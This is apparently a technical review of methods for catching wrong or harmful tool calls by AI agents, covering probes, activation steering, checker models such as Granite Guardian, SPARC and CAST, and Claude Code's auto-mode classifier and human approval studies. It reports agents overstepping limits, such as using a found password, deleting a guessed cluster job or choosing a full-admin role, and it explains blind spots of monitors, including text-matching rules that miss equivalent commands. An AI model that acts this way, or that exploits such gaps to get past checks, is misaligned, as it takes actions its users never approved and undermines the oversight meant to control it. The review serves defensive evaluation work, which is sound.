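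The tool vectors do not help repair a flagged call. In an earlier version of the study, Gemma 3 12B named the right tool for 95% of the Berkeley requests, while the tool with the nearest vector was right for only 66%. The researchers took the 10% of that model's calls with the smallest gaps and switched each to the tool with the nearest vector. This corrected 5 calls and made 21 correct ones wrong. The nearest vector is also least reliable on the flagged calls. Asking the model again, with its first answer and the leading alternatives listed, raised the number of correct MetaTool calls from 711 to 726 on Gemma 3 4B and from 713 to 721 on Qwen, but made no difference on Llama.

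### Switching the tool

A probe can predict the tool correctly without showing how the model chooses it. If requests that mention Tokyo's temperature usually lead to `get_weather`, the probe could predict the tool from traces of the topic, even if the model relied on something else. To test whether the tool vectors capture something the model uses, Wu and colleagues changed the hidden state and kept the request the same.

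To switch from tool a to tool b, they add the difference between the two tool vectors to the hidden state at the last token of the prompt:

h′ = h + α(v_b − v_a)

Here v_a and v_b are the averages for the two tools, and α sets the strength. The software does this once, before the model writes anything, and the model then generates the call as usual. In a test with five tools on Gemma 3 4B, switching the tool this way never worked at α = 0.5, worked 95% of the time at 0.7, and always worked at 1.0.

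In tests with 15 invented tools listed by name only, the intervention switched between 77% and 100% of single-turn calls on the eight models with at least 4 billion parameters. Each of those models was tested on 30 pairs of tools. On the four smaller models, the rate ranged from 3% on the 270-million-parameter Gemma to 87% on Qwen 3 1.7B. In the December revision, steering switched between 56% and 78% of held-out pairs.

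In more than 250 trials, random vectors of the same length never switched the tool, so the size of the push alone does not explain the switch. This supports the causal claim that changing the difference between the two tools' vectors, while keeping the request the same, changes the call. A probe's accuracy cannot support that claim.

When steering changes the tool, the arguments change too. Llama 3.1 8B, steered from the weather tool to web search, wrote `query: "weather in Tokyo"` instead of `location: "Tokyo"`. The model writes the arguments after the tool name, so they follow the new tool's schema. The values can still be hallucinated, even though the call is well-formed. When the researchers steered a question about Tokyo's weather to a food-ordering tool, Gemma 3 4B filled in a restaurant called "Pizza Palace".

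A less interesting explanation for the switch is that, close to the output, the added vector might simply raise the score of the new tool's name, much as editing the token probabilities would. In the original experiments, a vector aimed directly at the name's first token worked at least as well as the full difference on every model tested. The rest of the difference, scaled to the same length, switched at most 17% of calls.

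The revision repeats this test at earlier layers. After the researchers removed the parts of the vector that raise the tools' names, 92% to 100% of the switches remained at the middle layers where steering had its greatest advantage, but at most 2 of 210 pairs still switched at the last layer. The difference between tool vectors therefore seems to help determine the choice before the model converts it into a name.

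Steering fails when tools are nearly the same. It never switched the call among ten similar sports tools, because their vectors point in almost the same direction. This also limits the warning signal, since similar tools are easily confused and their vectors are the hardest to tell apart.

The causal result shows that the vectors carry information about which tool the model will call. It does not show that the gap can detect wrong choices, which can only be tested with the error counts. The results also do not extend to long tasks. On 20 airline customer-service tasks, Wu and colleagues replaced the agent's choice with the nearest tool whenever the two differed and the schema allowed it. The change in success rate ranged from −30 to +5 percentage points across five models.

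### Whether the request needs a tool

A hidden state can also reveal whether the model needs a tool at all. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a benchmark called When2Tool. Its tasks involve calculations, facts and step-by-step procedures, at three levels of difficulty. An easy task might be to add 20 and 20 or name the capital of France, while a hard one might be to do arithmetic with numbers in the trillions or give a fact about an invented place.

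The labels depend on the model. Sun and colleagues made each model answer every task without tools. If it succeeded, they labelled the tool unnecessary, and if it failed, necessary. They then recorded the hidden state at the last token of the prompt in every layer, joined these states into one long vector, and trained a logistic regression on 900 tasks. The AUROCs on 2,250 other tasks were:

| Model | All tasks | Easy | Medium | Hard |
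|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.894 | 0.864 | 0.831 | 0.904 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.948 | 0.933 | 0.906 | 0.948 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.927 | 0.892 | 0.867 | 0.884 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.957 | 0.955 | 0.907 | 0.941 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.952 | 0.951 | 0.903 | 0.939 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.936 | 0.906 | 0.849 | 0.956 |

The separate columns matter because a probe could get a high overall score just by distinguishing easy tasks from hard ones. The probe still does well within each difficulty level, but each level mixes 15 types of task, so part of its score may come from recognising the types that a model tends to fail. Sun and colleagues report that the probe also works on types left out of training, provided they belong to the same broad category as the training types.

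The title's claim that agents "already know" when to call tools goes further than a probe can show, because the model may not use the information present in its hidden state. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) trained one probe to predict whether a model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. Both often worked, but at the last token in the late layers, their learned directions were nearly perpendicular. A hidden state can therefore move far towards "needs a tool" while barely moving towards "will call a tool".

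That separation could help a developer catch tool bypass, which leaves no finished call to rate. A probe that runs before the model writes anything could trigger a warning if it predicts that a tool is necessary and the model then replies in prose. Sun and colleagues did not test their probe as a detector of this error. Their labels would be of little use for the bank's transfers, because no model can move money without a tool, but they are better suited to requests such as working out the interest on a loan.

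### A right tool with a wrong argument

None of these signals can distinguish a correct account number from a wrong one, because the hidden state at the end of the prompt is computed before the model writes the first digit. If the bank's software samples two `transfer_funds` calls from the same prompt, one to Maria and one to a stranger, the gap and the output of any probe on that state are the same for both. At most, such a probe could detect that a request lacks an account number and that the model is therefore likely to invent one.

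Wu and colleagues also tried to steer an argument while keeping the tool fixed. In Gemma 3 4B, they added a vector meant to change "Tokyo" to "Paris", but every argument value stayed the same in 30 trials. They intervened only at the last token of the prompt, so intervening at the argument's position might still work.

The bank could use the gap to ask the customer whether "sort out the £250" means paying Maria or requesting the money from her. Once the model has written the transfer, the bank still has to check the account number against the conversation and its own records.

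## A second model that judges and returns calls

A second language model can read the conversation and check the account number against it before the transfer runs. It can also explain what is wrong with a call, and the bank's software can send that explanation back so that the first model can write a better call. IBM has released two such systems. Granite Guardian answers yes or no, and SPARC returns a rejected call with suggested corrections.

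### Granite Guardian's yes-or-no check

Granite Guardian is a family of open models that detect problems in the inputs and outputs of other models, such as harmful content. IBM added a check for hallucinated tool calls in version 3.1. The developer supplies the conversation, the list of available tools and the proposed call, followed by a definition of the problem, which covers calls that violate the tool definitions and calls that are inconsistent with the request. The model outputs "yes" if the call fits the definition and "no" otherwise.

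In IBM's example, a user asks for the first 15 comments on video 456789123, and the assistant writes:

`{"name": "comment_list", "arguments": {"video_id": 456789123, "count": 15}}`

The tool's first argument is named `aweme_id`, so the right answer is "yes". A schema check would catch this error without a second model. The checker is more useful for a call with the right argument names and a count of 10, which fits the schema but contradicts the request.

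Developers can turn the answer into a risk score. Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues (2025), in *Granite Guardian*, add up the probabilities of the different ways of writing "yes" and "no" among the model's most likely tokens, then calculate:

risk = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If "yes" has a probability of 0.60, "Yes" 0.12 and "no" 0.18, the risk is 0.72 / 0.90, or 0.80. For the call with the wrong argument name, IBM's *Granite Guardian 3.1 8B* gives a risk of 0.990.

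IBM hired people to label part of the training data for harmful content. According to IBM's documentation, the company added synthetic data for tool calls. Padhi and colleagues describe how they generated synthetic examples of several other problems, but not of hallucinated calls.

Errors written for a test may be easier to detect than real ones. Version 3.1 had AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.88 on two test sets where a Mixtral model had written the errors deliberately. On six sets of Berkeley tasks, where the errors came from models trying to make correct calls, its AUROCs ranged from 0.67 to 0.83. The requests also differed, so the source of the errors may not explain the whole gap. Still, a bank should test a checker on its own agent's mistakes.

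### Fast and reasoning modes

Recent versions have a fast mode, in which the model writes only its verdict, and a slower reasoning mode, in which it first writes a step-by-step analysis. IBM warns that this analysis may not reflect how the model reached its verdict.

IBM Research's *Granite Guardian 4.1 8B*, the model card for the April 2026 version, reports balanced accuracy. This is the average of recall and the share of correct calls that the checker lets through. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does flagging every call. In fast mode, balanced accuracy rose from 0.74 in version 3.3 to 0.79 in version 4.1. Reasoning mode, which uses extra computation to produce an explanation, scored slightly lower in both versions, at 0.71 and 0.78.

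The average leaves out something a bank would need to know. A balanced accuracy of 0.79 could mean either of the following for 1,000 transfers, of which 100 are wrong:

| Recall | False alarm rate | Wrong transfers flagged | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 79% | 21% | 79 | 189 | 29% |
| 63% | 5% | 63 | 45 | 58% |

### The test behind the scores

These scores come from FC-RewardBench, a benchmark that Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues describe in *ToolRM* (2025). They built it from 1,500 single-turn Berkeley requests, each paired with a correct call and an incorrect one. To collect the incorrect calls, they ran 25 open models with 0.5 to 685 billion parameters, kept the outputs that differed from the correct call, and picked one at random for each request.

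| Error | Number of calls |
|---|---|
| Wrong argument value | 650 |
| Wrong function name | 403 |
| Wrong number of calls | 245 |
| Missing optional argument | 78 |
| Missing required argument | 45 |
| Wrong argument type | 43 |
| Unexpected argument | 21 |
| Wrong output format | 15 |

A schema check would catch the last four kinds, which make up 8% of the errors, and any function names that do not exist. Catching most of the others requires comparing the call with the request.

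Agarwal and colleagues also ran an easier test with the benchmark. They gave six large general-purpose models both calls for a request and told them to pick the correct one. All six were right more than 80% of the time. A checker screening a real transfer gets only one call, with no correct alternative to compare it to.

The researchers then trained their own models, called ToolRM, to give each call a numerical score. Training raises the score of the correct call, r₊, above the score of the incorrect one, r₋, by maximising

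P(correct call preferred) = exp(r₊) / (exp(r₊) + exp(r₋))

Scores of 2 and 1 give a probability of 0.73. The versions with 7 and 14 billion parameters picked the correct call more often than any of the larger general-purpose models.

The test compares scores only within a request, so it doesn't show that ToolRM is a good detector. Suppose the correct call scores 2 and the incorrect call scores 1 for one request, while for another the correct call scores −1 and the incorrect call scores −3. Both pairs are in the right order, but any threshold low enough to let through both correct calls would also let through the incorrect call that scored 1.

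ToolRM is better suited to choosing among several versions of a call. When the researchers sampled 32 calls per request and kept the one with the highest score, the accuracy of a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 39.5% to 64.4% across five benchmarks. Larger models gained less, and some lost accuracy in multi-turn conversations. An 8-billion-parameter xLAM model fell from 67.0% to 61.6% on the multi-turn Berkeley tasks.

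### SPARC's rules, judges and conversions

SPARC stands for Semantic Pre-execution Analysis for Reliable Calls. Wright, Tsay and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)*, describe it as one of ten open-source components that developers can add to an existing agent. It takes the conversation, the tool definitions and the proposed call, and applies three kinds of check:

| Check | Method | Problem it could find in the bank's app |
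|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Fixed rules | A call to the non-existent `send_money`, or no amount |
| Meaning | One or more language models as judges | `request_funds` when the customer wants to pay |
| Conversion | A language model that writes conversion code | An amount in pounds for a tool that expects pence |

The judges assess a call's meaning, including whether the tool suits the request, whether the conversation supports the arguments, whether the model invented any values, and whether the values match the format in the tool's description. SPARC can also check for unmet prerequisites, such as when the model proposes a transfer before `find_payee` has returned an account number.

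The conversion step can correct a call without sending it back. If the customer says £250 and the tool expects pence, generated code can change 250 to 25000. This saves a retry, but a mistake in the code could turn a correct amount into a wrong one. Wright and colleagues do not report a separate test of the conversions.

Developers choose how much checking to run. *SPARC*, the software's documentation, recommends rules alone for tools with few or simple arguments. A "fast track" adds two general judges, one to detect invented values and one to check whether the call meets the task's constraints. A "slow track" runs more comprehensive checks.

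### From rejection to approval

The documentation includes a call that should fail. A user asks for an email to `team@company.com` about a meeting, and the model writes a `send_email` call addressed to `teams@company.com`. If the checks work as intended, the following happens:

1. The rules find no problem, because the tool exists and all the arguments have the right types.
2. A judge compares the address with the conversation and finds the extra "s". SPARC rejects the call and returns the evidence and a suggested correction.
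3. The agent's software does not send the email. It gives the critique to the model and asks for another call.
4. The model writes a new call with the correct address. SPARC checks it and, if it finds no other problem, approves it.
5. The software sends the email.

The body of the email may also be a problem. It reads "Meeting scheduled for tomorrow", but the user never said when the meeting was. A strict judge would reject this too, and the model can't find the date by trying again. It has to ask the user or leave the date out.

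A strict check can also reject text that the user expected the model to write. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh found that their detector flags the subject and body a model makes up for a request such as "Send an email about X", although a person might accept both. A bank could let the model write the payment reference but require that the account and amount be supported by the conversation.

Repairing a call before it runs can save a lot of work. Shan and colleagues measured what happened when coding agents executed hallucinated calls and then tried to recover. Successful recoveries took a median of three steps and 22,400 tokens. In 30.3% of cases, the agent never retried the failed action successfully. In live runs with StateMirror, the agent repaired 97.8% of hallucinated calls before they ran.

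### The effect on airline tasks

Wright and colleagues tested SPARC on the airline part of τ-bench, which has 50 tasks such as changing or cancelling a simulated customer's booking. In the main experiment, GPT-4o was both the agent and the checker. SPARC used its rules and the two general judges, and returned rejected calls for another try.

The share of attempts that succeeded rose from 0.470 to 0.485. The share of tasks on which all four attempts succeeded, called pass^4, rose from 0.260 to 0.300. Pass^4 measures consistency. An agent that books the right flight in three of four attempts gets no credit for that task, because the failed attempt would leave a customer with the wrong flight.

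The documentation also gives the scores for two and three attempts. If the agent tried each task four times, only one set of results fits all the published scores:

| Successful attempts out of four | Tasks without SPARC | Tasks with SPARC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 15 |
| 1 | 8 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 |
| 4 | 13 | 15 |

SPARC therefore added three successes in 200 attempts and raised the number of tasks with a perfect record by two. Differences this small could be due to chance. The documentation also reports a 300% improvement in pass^4 when GPT-4o checks the smaller GPT-4o Mini, but this is an increase from one task to four.

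Pass^4 requires an agent to succeed on every attempt, and SPARC's retries take place within each attempt. The documentation describes the larger gains in pass^4 as better performance when agents have several attempts, but the metric does not give an agent extra chances.

Wright and colleagues do not report a false alarm rate. Task success combines the benefit of repairing wrong calls with the harm of rejecting correct ones, so a small gain could come from many repairs partly offset by many rejections of correct calls.

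### SPARC's detection results

The documentation reports that SPARC, with the much larger Llama 4 Maverick as the judge, had an accuracy of 88.1% on another dataset, FC-RewardBench. The benchmark has equal numbers of correct and incorrect calls, so this is also SPARC's balanced accuracy and can be compared with Granite Guardian's 0.79. SPARC took 2.5 seconds per call.

The documentation gives a true positive rate of 84.3% and a true negative rate of 91.9%, but does not define "positive". If it means a wrong call, the judge catches 84% of wrong calls and wrongly flags 8% of correct ones. If it means a correct call, the judge catches 92% of wrong calls and wrongly flags 16% of correct ones.

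The multi-turn results are less impressive than they look. With Microsoft's Phi-4 as the judge, the documentation reports a precision of 94.4%, a recall of 90.5% and an accuracy of 86.6%, and describes this as excellent. These figures can all be true only if about 90% of the calls belonged to the positive class and SPARC misjudged about half of the rest. SPARC therefore either flagged about half of the correct calls, if "positive" means a wrong call, or missed about half of the wrong ones, if it means a correct call.

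### When a checker rejects too many calls

A checker's false alarms can make an agent perform worse than it would without one. *CAST* (Saeidi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed this with Qwen3-32B as the agent on customer-service tasks for a shop, an airline, a telecoms company and a telehealth provider. The checker reviewed each proposed tool call or message to the customer and returned any it judged wrong.

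The researchers compared general-purpose models with two small checkers of their own. To train the checkers, they ran an agent five times on each of 500 shop tasks. A group of models then labelled every action, with access to information such as the correct solution when available. The checkers learned to give the same verdict and an explanation using only what the agent knew at that point.

The false alarm rates in this table are calculated from the shares of correct actions that each checker flagged and let through. The success rates are averages over the four kinds of task.

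| Checker | False alarm rate | Success in one attempt | Success in all four attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 31.7% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 66% | 22.8% | 6.0% |
| CAST, 4 billion parameters | 18% | 31.8% | 15.9% |
| CAST, 8 billion parameters | 15% | 30.4% | 19.5% |

GPT-4.1 flagged about two-thirds of the correct actions. At that rate, it would wrongly reject about 13 actions in a task with 20 correct ones, and each rejection could lead the agent to replace a correct action with a wrong one. The 8-billion-parameter checker would wrongly reject about three. Both small checkers made the agent more consistent but hardly changed how often it succeeded in a single attempt.

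GPT-4.1 is an old model, and a current one may judge better. But the experiment shows that a general-purpose model with a checking prompt can do harm, so a developer needs to compare the agent's performance with and without the checker.

A useful critique must also lead to a better action. After feedback from the small checkers, the agent corrected 82% to 88% of its faulty actions, depending on the kind of error. It sometimes kept its original action despite the critique, which is a problem if the critique is right but prevents a false alarm from changing a correct action.

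Allowing more retries does not reliably help. Saeidi and colleagues tried limits of two to five rounds with the smaller checker. Qwen3-32B was most consistent with a limit of three, and an agent trained to use critiques was most consistent with four, but token use kept rising with the limit. After the last round, the bank could send a disputed transfer to a clerk.

### Errors the model and its checker share

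A checker gives less protection if it tends to make the same mistakes as the agent. For example, a conversation that leads the agent to choose the wrong Maria may well mislead the checker too. Suppose the agent gets 10% of transfers wrong. If the checker misses 20% of those errors, 2% of all transfers run with an error. If both models misunderstand the same requests, the checker might miss 60% of the errors, and 6% of all transfers would run with one.

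Language models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Agreement was substantially higher between models that were individually accurate or had the same developer or base architecture. A stronger checker may therefore miss fewer errors overall but still share many of the agent's remaining ones. Part of the agreement may arise because some wrong answers are nearly right, and accurate models are more likely to choose those.

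A different type of checker may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models at grading against a list of criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, and more advanced versions did not remove the correlation. Shared training data or unstated grading conventions could be the reason.

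Neither study tested tool calls, and the evidence from tool-call experiments is indirect. SPARC's documentation claims that GPT-4o Mini benefits more from checks by GPT-4o than from checking itself, but it gives no result for self-checking. In Saeidi and colleagues' tests, checks by a larger Qwen3 model lowered the agent's success rate from 31.7% to 24.1%, about as much as checks by GPT-4.1 did. Using a checker from another developer did not prevent the drop, probably because false alarms did more harm than errors shared by the agent and checker.

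Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's detector is a clearer example of a shared weakness. It is a small add-on to the agent's own model that uses the model's hidden states and names the unsupported argument, for example "ungrounded: date". It is reliable only if those states reflect that the information is missing. If a user says "2 PM" and the tool needs a full date and time, the model may invent the date, and the detector sometimes lets the call through.

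A separate checker was no more robust than Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's detector when the tools changed. They trained a second model as the checker, using the same labels, and tested both on calls by an xLAM model. On a different set of tasks, the checker's AUROC fell from 0.903 to 0.630 and the detector's from 0.926 to 0.649.

Training an agent on a checker's approvals could make their errors more alike. Saeidi and colleagues trained agents on successful runs in which their checker had reviewed every action. Adding a checker to the trained 4-billion-parameter agent lowered the share of shop tasks it completed in all four attempts from 16.5% to 9.6%. The agent may already have learned to avoid the errors the checker would catch, or its remaining errors may be ones the checker also accepts. On the airline tasks, which were not used in training, adding a checker to the 8-billion-parameter agent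 raised that share from 6% to 12%.

Giving the checker new evidence is a more direct remedy than choosing a different model. Two models that see only the conversation may both accept account 20418837 as Maria's. If the bank's software looks up the account holder and finds another name, a fixed rule can stop the transfer even if both models would have accepted the account.

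## Automatic blocking and human approval in Claude Code

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, either a person or a second model can review a proposed call before it runs. In manual mode, the user has to approve most shell commands, file edits and network requests. In March 2026 Anthropic added auto mode, in which the second model reviews calls instead. The launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, describes it as a safer alternative to skipping all permission checks, which some developers did to avoid the interruptions.

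Auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's current *Permission modes* documentation lists it as the default for interactive sessions on every plan.

### Harmful calls and hallucinated calls

Anthropic calls the second model a classifier. It looks for calls that are harmful or go beyond what the user asked for, and only some of these are hallucinated. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic tuned the classifier to catch two problems. One is an overeager agent, which understands the task but takes a step the user wouldn't approve, such as using a password it happened to find. The other is an honest mistake about what a call will affect, such as treating a shared resource as a test copy.

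One example from Anthropic's incident log involves a guessed argument. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent listed the jobs on a computing cluster, picked the one with the closest name and tried to delete it. Auto mode is designed to block this call, because the user may have meant a different job and the chosen one could belong to someone else. In another case, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier blocked that call, although a schema check would probably have passed it.

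The overlap is only partial:

| Call | Hallucinated? | Expected result in auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a job whose identifier the agent guessed | Yes | Blocked |
| Searching the project for a function the agent invented | Yes | Runs without review |
| Overwriting the history of the correct branch without being asked | No | Blocked |

The classifier also can't check where a value came from, because it receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier calls. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad call, and it removes the results because they may contain malicious instructions. When the company tried including both, the classifier did worse on overeager actions.

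Anthropic acknowledges that if the user never mentioned job abc123, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found that identifier in a query or made it up. A bank that copied this design would have the same problem with transfers, because the classifier would never receive the account number that `find_payee` returned.

Claude Code makes up for some of this missing evidence. Before a command that would discard uncommitted changes, the software runs `git status` and reports to the classifier whether any exist. The classifier also blocks a command such as `rm -rf "$FOLDER"` if nothing in the conversation it receives gives `FOLDER` a value. The agent can then write out the actual path, which the classifier can judge.

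### A fast stage and a slow stage

Most calls never reach the classifier. Claude Code first applies the user's rules, then automatically runs most read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder, which the user can review through version control. The classifier reviews most of the rest, including shell commands and calls to outside services.

In the first stage, the model is told to lean towards blocking and writes a single token, yes or no. If it allows the call, the call runs. Otherwise, the second stage gives the model the same input but changes the final instruction, telling it to reason before deciding. The software can therefore reuse most of the computation from the first stage.

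Anthropic tested the stages on real calls by its employees, on real overeager actions, and on synthetic attempts to send private data elsewhere:

| | False alarms, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Of every 10,000 harmless calls, the first stage alone would block 850, and the two stages together would block 40. The second stage therefore reverses about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but it also lets through about 11% of the overeager actions that the first stage caught.

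Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous calls are. Suppose missing a dangerous call is nine times as bad as blocking a harmless one. The second stage prevents 8.1 false alarms per 100 harmless calls but adds 10.4 misses per 100 dangerous ones, so it is worthwhile if fewer than about 8% of calls are dangerous. The share in ordinary coding sessions is probably well below that.

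The 17% is a rough figure because it represents about nine of 52 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The test set also contains only actions that an employee denied or that someone flagged later, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. The false alarm rate is also uncertain because Anthropic does not specify whether the 10,000 calls include those that normally skip the classifier. If they do, the rate among reviewed calls is higher than 0.4%.

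In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" is asking the agent to tidy a proposed code change, but hasn't authorised it to overwrite the branch's history. Two independent studies found much higher miss rates on deliberately ambiguous requests: *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

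### What happens after a block

Claude Code tells the agent why an action was blocked and instructs it to find a safer approach rather than a way around the block. This resembles SPARC's repair by critique, but the reason is usually just the name of a rule, such as "Production Deploy". After a false alarm, the agent typically needs one extra attempt. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a similar reviewer. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions from *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), the reviewer denied seven. The agent then found a safer route in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

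If the classifier blocks three calls in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve calls. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the call they are asked about. If false alarms were independent and occurred at a rate of 0.4%, the chance that three given calls in a row were all false alarms would be about 1 in 16 million. A run of three therefore almost certainly has a common cause. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, but the agent may also be persisting with a dangerous plan.

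Some sessions run without a user to ask. In March, Claude Code ended such a session when it reached either limit. The current version skips the blocked call and lets the agent continue with the rest of the task.

A user can also clear many blocks by describing the exact action. Anthropic's configuration guide gives "force-push this branch" as a sufficient instruction and "clean up the repo" as too general. The approval normally covers one action and can't override the strictest rules, which include a ban on sending private data outside.

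Users who want to review a certain command every time can write a rule that forces a prompt before the classifier runs. These rules compare text, so they can miss equivalent commands. For example, a rule for commands that begin with `git push` does not match `git -C project push`, which does the same thing in another folder.

### A dangerous command among routine prompts

Returning control to the user helps only if the user notices a bad call. In a study Anthropic published in August 2026, people rarely did. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who used Claude Code in a test environment instead of on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text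 had changed.

The testers blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published counts give the full comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught only 6 (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands the classifier allowed. If Claude Code had asked people about every call the classifier let through, the share of dangerous commands blocked would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%.

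The share of dangerous commands that people blocked also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it sells Claude Code, and it published the study in the article that announced auto mode as the default. The article also reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The article doesn't list the dangerous commands or report how often the testers and the classifier blocked safe ones. A reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100% on the published measure. The testers may have been less careful than they would have been with their own files, and commands chosen to be clearly dangerous may have been unusually easy for the classifier to catch.

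Data from ordinary use support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people have stopped reading them.

Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. A developer working on a live database might prefer manual approval because the work is risky.

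### Why people catch more errors in other studies

People did much better in two smaller experiments. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people without a software background to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails and travel. Eleven of the agent's 18 actions were necessary, and seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the task. The 34 participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the unnecessary ones and let 94.1% of the necessary ones run.

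The second experiment tested what an approval prompt should show. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send the auditor that file. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the request looks harmless if the prompt shows only the last step.

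Eighty volunteers, 20 for each of four types of prompt, made 12 decisions each. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| Information in the prompt | Unsafe requests blocked | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact arguments | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Arguments, the user's restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
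| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect had an uncertain benefit over listing the same facts in order. Hossain and colleagues estimate that, after adjustment, stating the combined effect lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Better prompts also made people slightly more likely to refuse a safe request.

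Several differences could explain why Anthropic's testers caught so little. They saw one dangerous command among what could be dozens of routine ones, while 39% of the actions in Yan's study and half of those in Hossain and colleagues' were bad. People who often find something wrong have more reason to keep looking. Participants in the other two studies also made only 12 or 18 decisions, and Yan's participants read plain descriptions instead of shell commands. The definition of an error matters too, since most people approved the agent's unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, and some of them may have wanted it.

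Cutting the number of prompts did not help in Yan's study. Another 35 participants first chose whether to always allow, never allow or be asked each time about each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. Prompts fell from 18 to an average of 10.9, but the group blocked only about 40% of the unnecessary actions. Most of the others ran because participants approved them when asked. The groups were not fully randomised, since Yan later recruited extra participants only for this group.

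Outside experiments, some users avoid prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and identifies problems with user review in 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but does not show what the script will do.

Repeated approval is also weak evidence that a user trusts the agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that software practitioners may keep approving actions because of fatigue and pressure to deliver, and recommends that approval prompts show whether an action can be undone.

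### When asking a person pays

These catch rates can be included in the two-way threshold from the MICE experiments, under which software should execute a call only above 90% confidence if a wrong call that runs scores −9. Let p be the probability that the call is correct and r the share of wrong calls that the reviewer blocks. As before, a correct call that runs scores 1 and a blocked call scores 0. Each question subtracts 0.1 for the time and attention it takes. Assume for now that the reviewer never rejects a correct call.

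| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Execute | p − 9(1 − p) |
| Block | 0 |
| Ask | p − 9(1 − r)(1 − p) − 0.1 |

Asking is better than executing if the errors it prevents are worth more than the question costs, so 9r(1 − p) must be greater than 0.1. Rearranging gives

p < 1 − 0.1 / (9r)

Asking is better than blocking if its own expected value is above 0, which requires

p > (0.1 + 9(1 − r)) / (1 + 9(1 − r))

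A reviewer who catches every error has r = 1, so the limits are 0.10 and 0.99. For the average tester in Anthropic's study, r is 0.136 and the limits almost meet:

| Reviewer | Wrong calls blocked | Confidence at which asking pays |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0.10 to 0.99 |
| Tester early in a session | 17% | 0.89 to 0.93 |
| Average tester | 13.6% | 0.90 to 0.92 |
| Tester after 50 or more prompts | 5% | Never |

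If the reviewer is the average tester, the software should therefore block calls with a confidence below about 0.90, execute those above 0.92 without asking, and ask only about calls in between. Even for those calls, asking gains little. At a confidence of 0.90, where executing and blocking are both worth 0, asking the average tester is worth 0.02, compared with 0.80 for a perfect reviewer. With these values, asking a reviewer who catches less than about 11% of wrong calls is never worthwhile.

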